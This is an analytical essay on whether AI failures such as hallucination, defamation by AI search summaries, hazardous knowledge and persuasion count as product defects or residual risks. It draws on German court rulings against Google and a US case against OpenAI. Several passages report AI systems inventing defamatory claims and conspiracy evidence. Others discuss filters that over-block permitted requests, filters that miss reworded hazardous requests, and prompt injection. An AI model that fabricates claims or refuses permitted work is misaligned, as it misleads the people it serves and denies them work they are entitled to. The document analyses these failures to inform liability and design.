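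The publisher had complained in February, first by email and then through Google's online form. A similar overview appeared eight days after the first complaint. Later versions told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court still issued the order, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. People who prefer the risk label cite this unpredictability as a reason not to expect a complete fix, but the Munich court treated it as a reason for an order backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

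The ruling doesn't require Google to prevent every error. The court considered whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publisher had complained. In June, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches, attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. He wrote to Google on the day he learned of it, and Google declined to act. The court found that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

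German courts disagree about how far this responsibility extends. Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court, rejected a perfume company's claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its fragrances. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the court thought that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the search company merely provides the technical framework. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation, so both rulings may stand.

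In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on liability and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. He doesn't discuss the Berlin decision, and that decision makes the pattern look less settled. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling could give lower courts clearer guidance.

Fault mattered much more in an American case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and could not reasonably have taken the claim as fact. The court also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a model it knew could make mistakes, since this would amount to liability without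 fault. The Munich court, by contrast, found that the overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable.

### The case for calling them risks

People who prefer the risk label can point out that no patch exists for hallucination as a whole. Google can correct what its system writes about one publisher, but no developer can promise that a general assistant will never state a falsehood, unless the assistant hardly ever answers. A company that claimed to have fixed hallucination would mislead its users, who might then stop checking the assistant's answers.

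*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that treating hallucination only as a technical flaw, to be fixed by raising accuracy, is too narrow. As a system sounds more authoritative, people rely on it less critically and become more vulnerable to the errors that remain, which they call the accuracy paradox. The lawyer who stops checking citations because errors have become rare is an example. They also note that accurate statements can manipulate people, so a developer who fixed every false claim would still not have dealt with misleading selections of true ones.

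They don't oppose improving accuracy, and their argument is a good reason not to stop there. Their claim that hallucination is inherent to predicting text is less convincing, because the theory of pretraining supports it only for a model that doesn't abstain often enough.

Grünecker warns that liability for every false answer might also encourage overly restrictive moderation. Developers set a filter's threshold by weighing missed harm against wrongful blocks, and damages make only missed harm more expensive for them. If nobody can claim compensation for a useless refusal, developers will block or withhold more than is good for users as a group.

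### The case for calling them defects

The risk label can also become an excuse. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google responded to the Munich decision by saying that overviews can occasionally miss context and that people can verify what they read. Both points are true, but neither is a reason for Google not to check a particular statement after the person it concerns has complained.

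Developers have less reason to prevent errors when the people harmed bear the losses. Requiring developers to compensate them strengthens that incentive, much as a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers gives developers a reason to make models abstain when unsure. Liability can provide only part of this incentive, because most people never notice that an answer was wrong, and few of those who do would sue.

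Recent progress is another reason to be wary of calling these failures "inherent". The best net score on AA-Omniscience has risen sharply, and successful prompt injections have become much rarer. Anyone who had accepted the failure rates of 2025 as unavoidable in a useful model would have excused errors that developers later prevented.

Some remaining errors may have no feasible fix, but these improvements suggest that a developer who calls a failure unavoidable should have to say which methods it tried and what drawbacks each had. In the Munich case, Google made such a claim about AI search and could not support it.

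### A defect up to a point

A middle position treats a failure as a defect to the extent that a feasible design would have avoided it at acceptable cost. Whatever remains is residual risk. This resembles the American test for design, but it can divide one failure into two parts instead of giving a single verdict. A change in design is worth making if

errors avoided × harm of each > right answers lost × value of each + other costs

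The same model can be defective in one product and not in another. In the experiment in which four models checked their own answers, the check removed 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's 28 wrong answers and 10 of its right ones for every 100 hard questions. The check is therefore worth having if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true of a tool for doctors. If such a tool performed like this and its maker left the check out, 19 of the 28 errors would come from a defect, and the other 9 would be residual risk unless a better method was available. In a quiz game, where a wrong answer does almost no harm, all 28 might be acceptable.

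To apply the test, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers are poorly placed to do this alone when much of the harm falls on other people. The test also requires evidence about alternative designs, and developers hold most of that evidence. If an injured person has to prove that a better design existed, a company that publishes little about its methods gains an advantage. Courts can reduce that advantage by putting more of the burden of proof on the developer, as the Munich court did when Google claimed that AI search could not survive liability.

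The classification can also change over time. Under the CVE rules, an encryption method that was once secure may count as a vulnerability when faster computers can break it, even though nobody has changed the code. Similarly, a residual risk in this year's model may be a defect in next year's if someone finds a practical way to remove it.

This test separates ignorance from invention fairly clearly in cases of **hallucination**. Not knowing a stranger's birthday is no defect, since no feasible training set contains every birthday, but inventing one usually is, because the model could have abstained and lost almost nothing. The same applies to an example Li and colleagues cite, in which ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. A guess about a private person is very unlikely to be right, and a false one can do great harm.

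Misreporting a document is also a strong candidate for a defect, because the system has the information it needs to answer correctly. The case is stronger after a complaint. Google can't verify every sentence its system might write in advance, but once a publisher has identified a false one, comparing it with the sources takes little effort. Errors that remain despite good abstention, careful reading and a working complaints process are residual risk, and the developer should disclose how common they are.

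Whether hazardous knowledge counts as a defect depends on what the product is. If the product is only the model, its general skill at finding security flaws is not a defect, because nobody has shown how to remove that skill and keep the ability to debug. But the filters and access checks are part of the design if the product is the whole system that customers use. A filter that misses an obvious rewording of a hazardous request may then be defective, even though the model is not.

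A filter can also be defective because it blocks too much. If Fable 5's retrained biology classifier catches hazardous requests about as well as the old one, most of the earlier wrongful blocks were avoidable in principle. It is less clear whether avoiding them in June would have justified delaying the model.

A model's knowledge of particular weapons is closer to a defect than its general skill is, because filtering similar material out of the training data has not measurably reduced the general ability of small models. The case for calling it a defect is strongest against a developer that publishes a model's weights without such filtering, since the developer can't rely on a filter or an identity check after release. But the experiments used harmless stand-ins and models far smaller than the leading ones, so a court or regulator that declared a large unfiltered model defective today would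 be going beyond the evidence.

A model that persuades people with accurate and balanced information is doing what it should, so this is not a defect. But a simple instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and no worse at rebutting them, and GPT-5.2 usually declined to promote them. A new model that readily makes up evidence for a conspiracy theory therefore has a defect that its developer could at least reduce. The customer who asked for the falsehoods shares the blame, but a developer can foresee that some customers will ask.

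Misleading people with selected true statements remains a risk for now, since no one has shown a reliable way to prevent it without also suppressing legitimate argument. Calling any of this a defect would seldom lead to compensation, because a voter who changes sides over a false claim has usually suffered no injury, property damage or financial loss that a court could measure, and may never learn that the claim was false. For persuasion, regulators and the public depend more on developers testing their models and publishing the results than on lawsuits.
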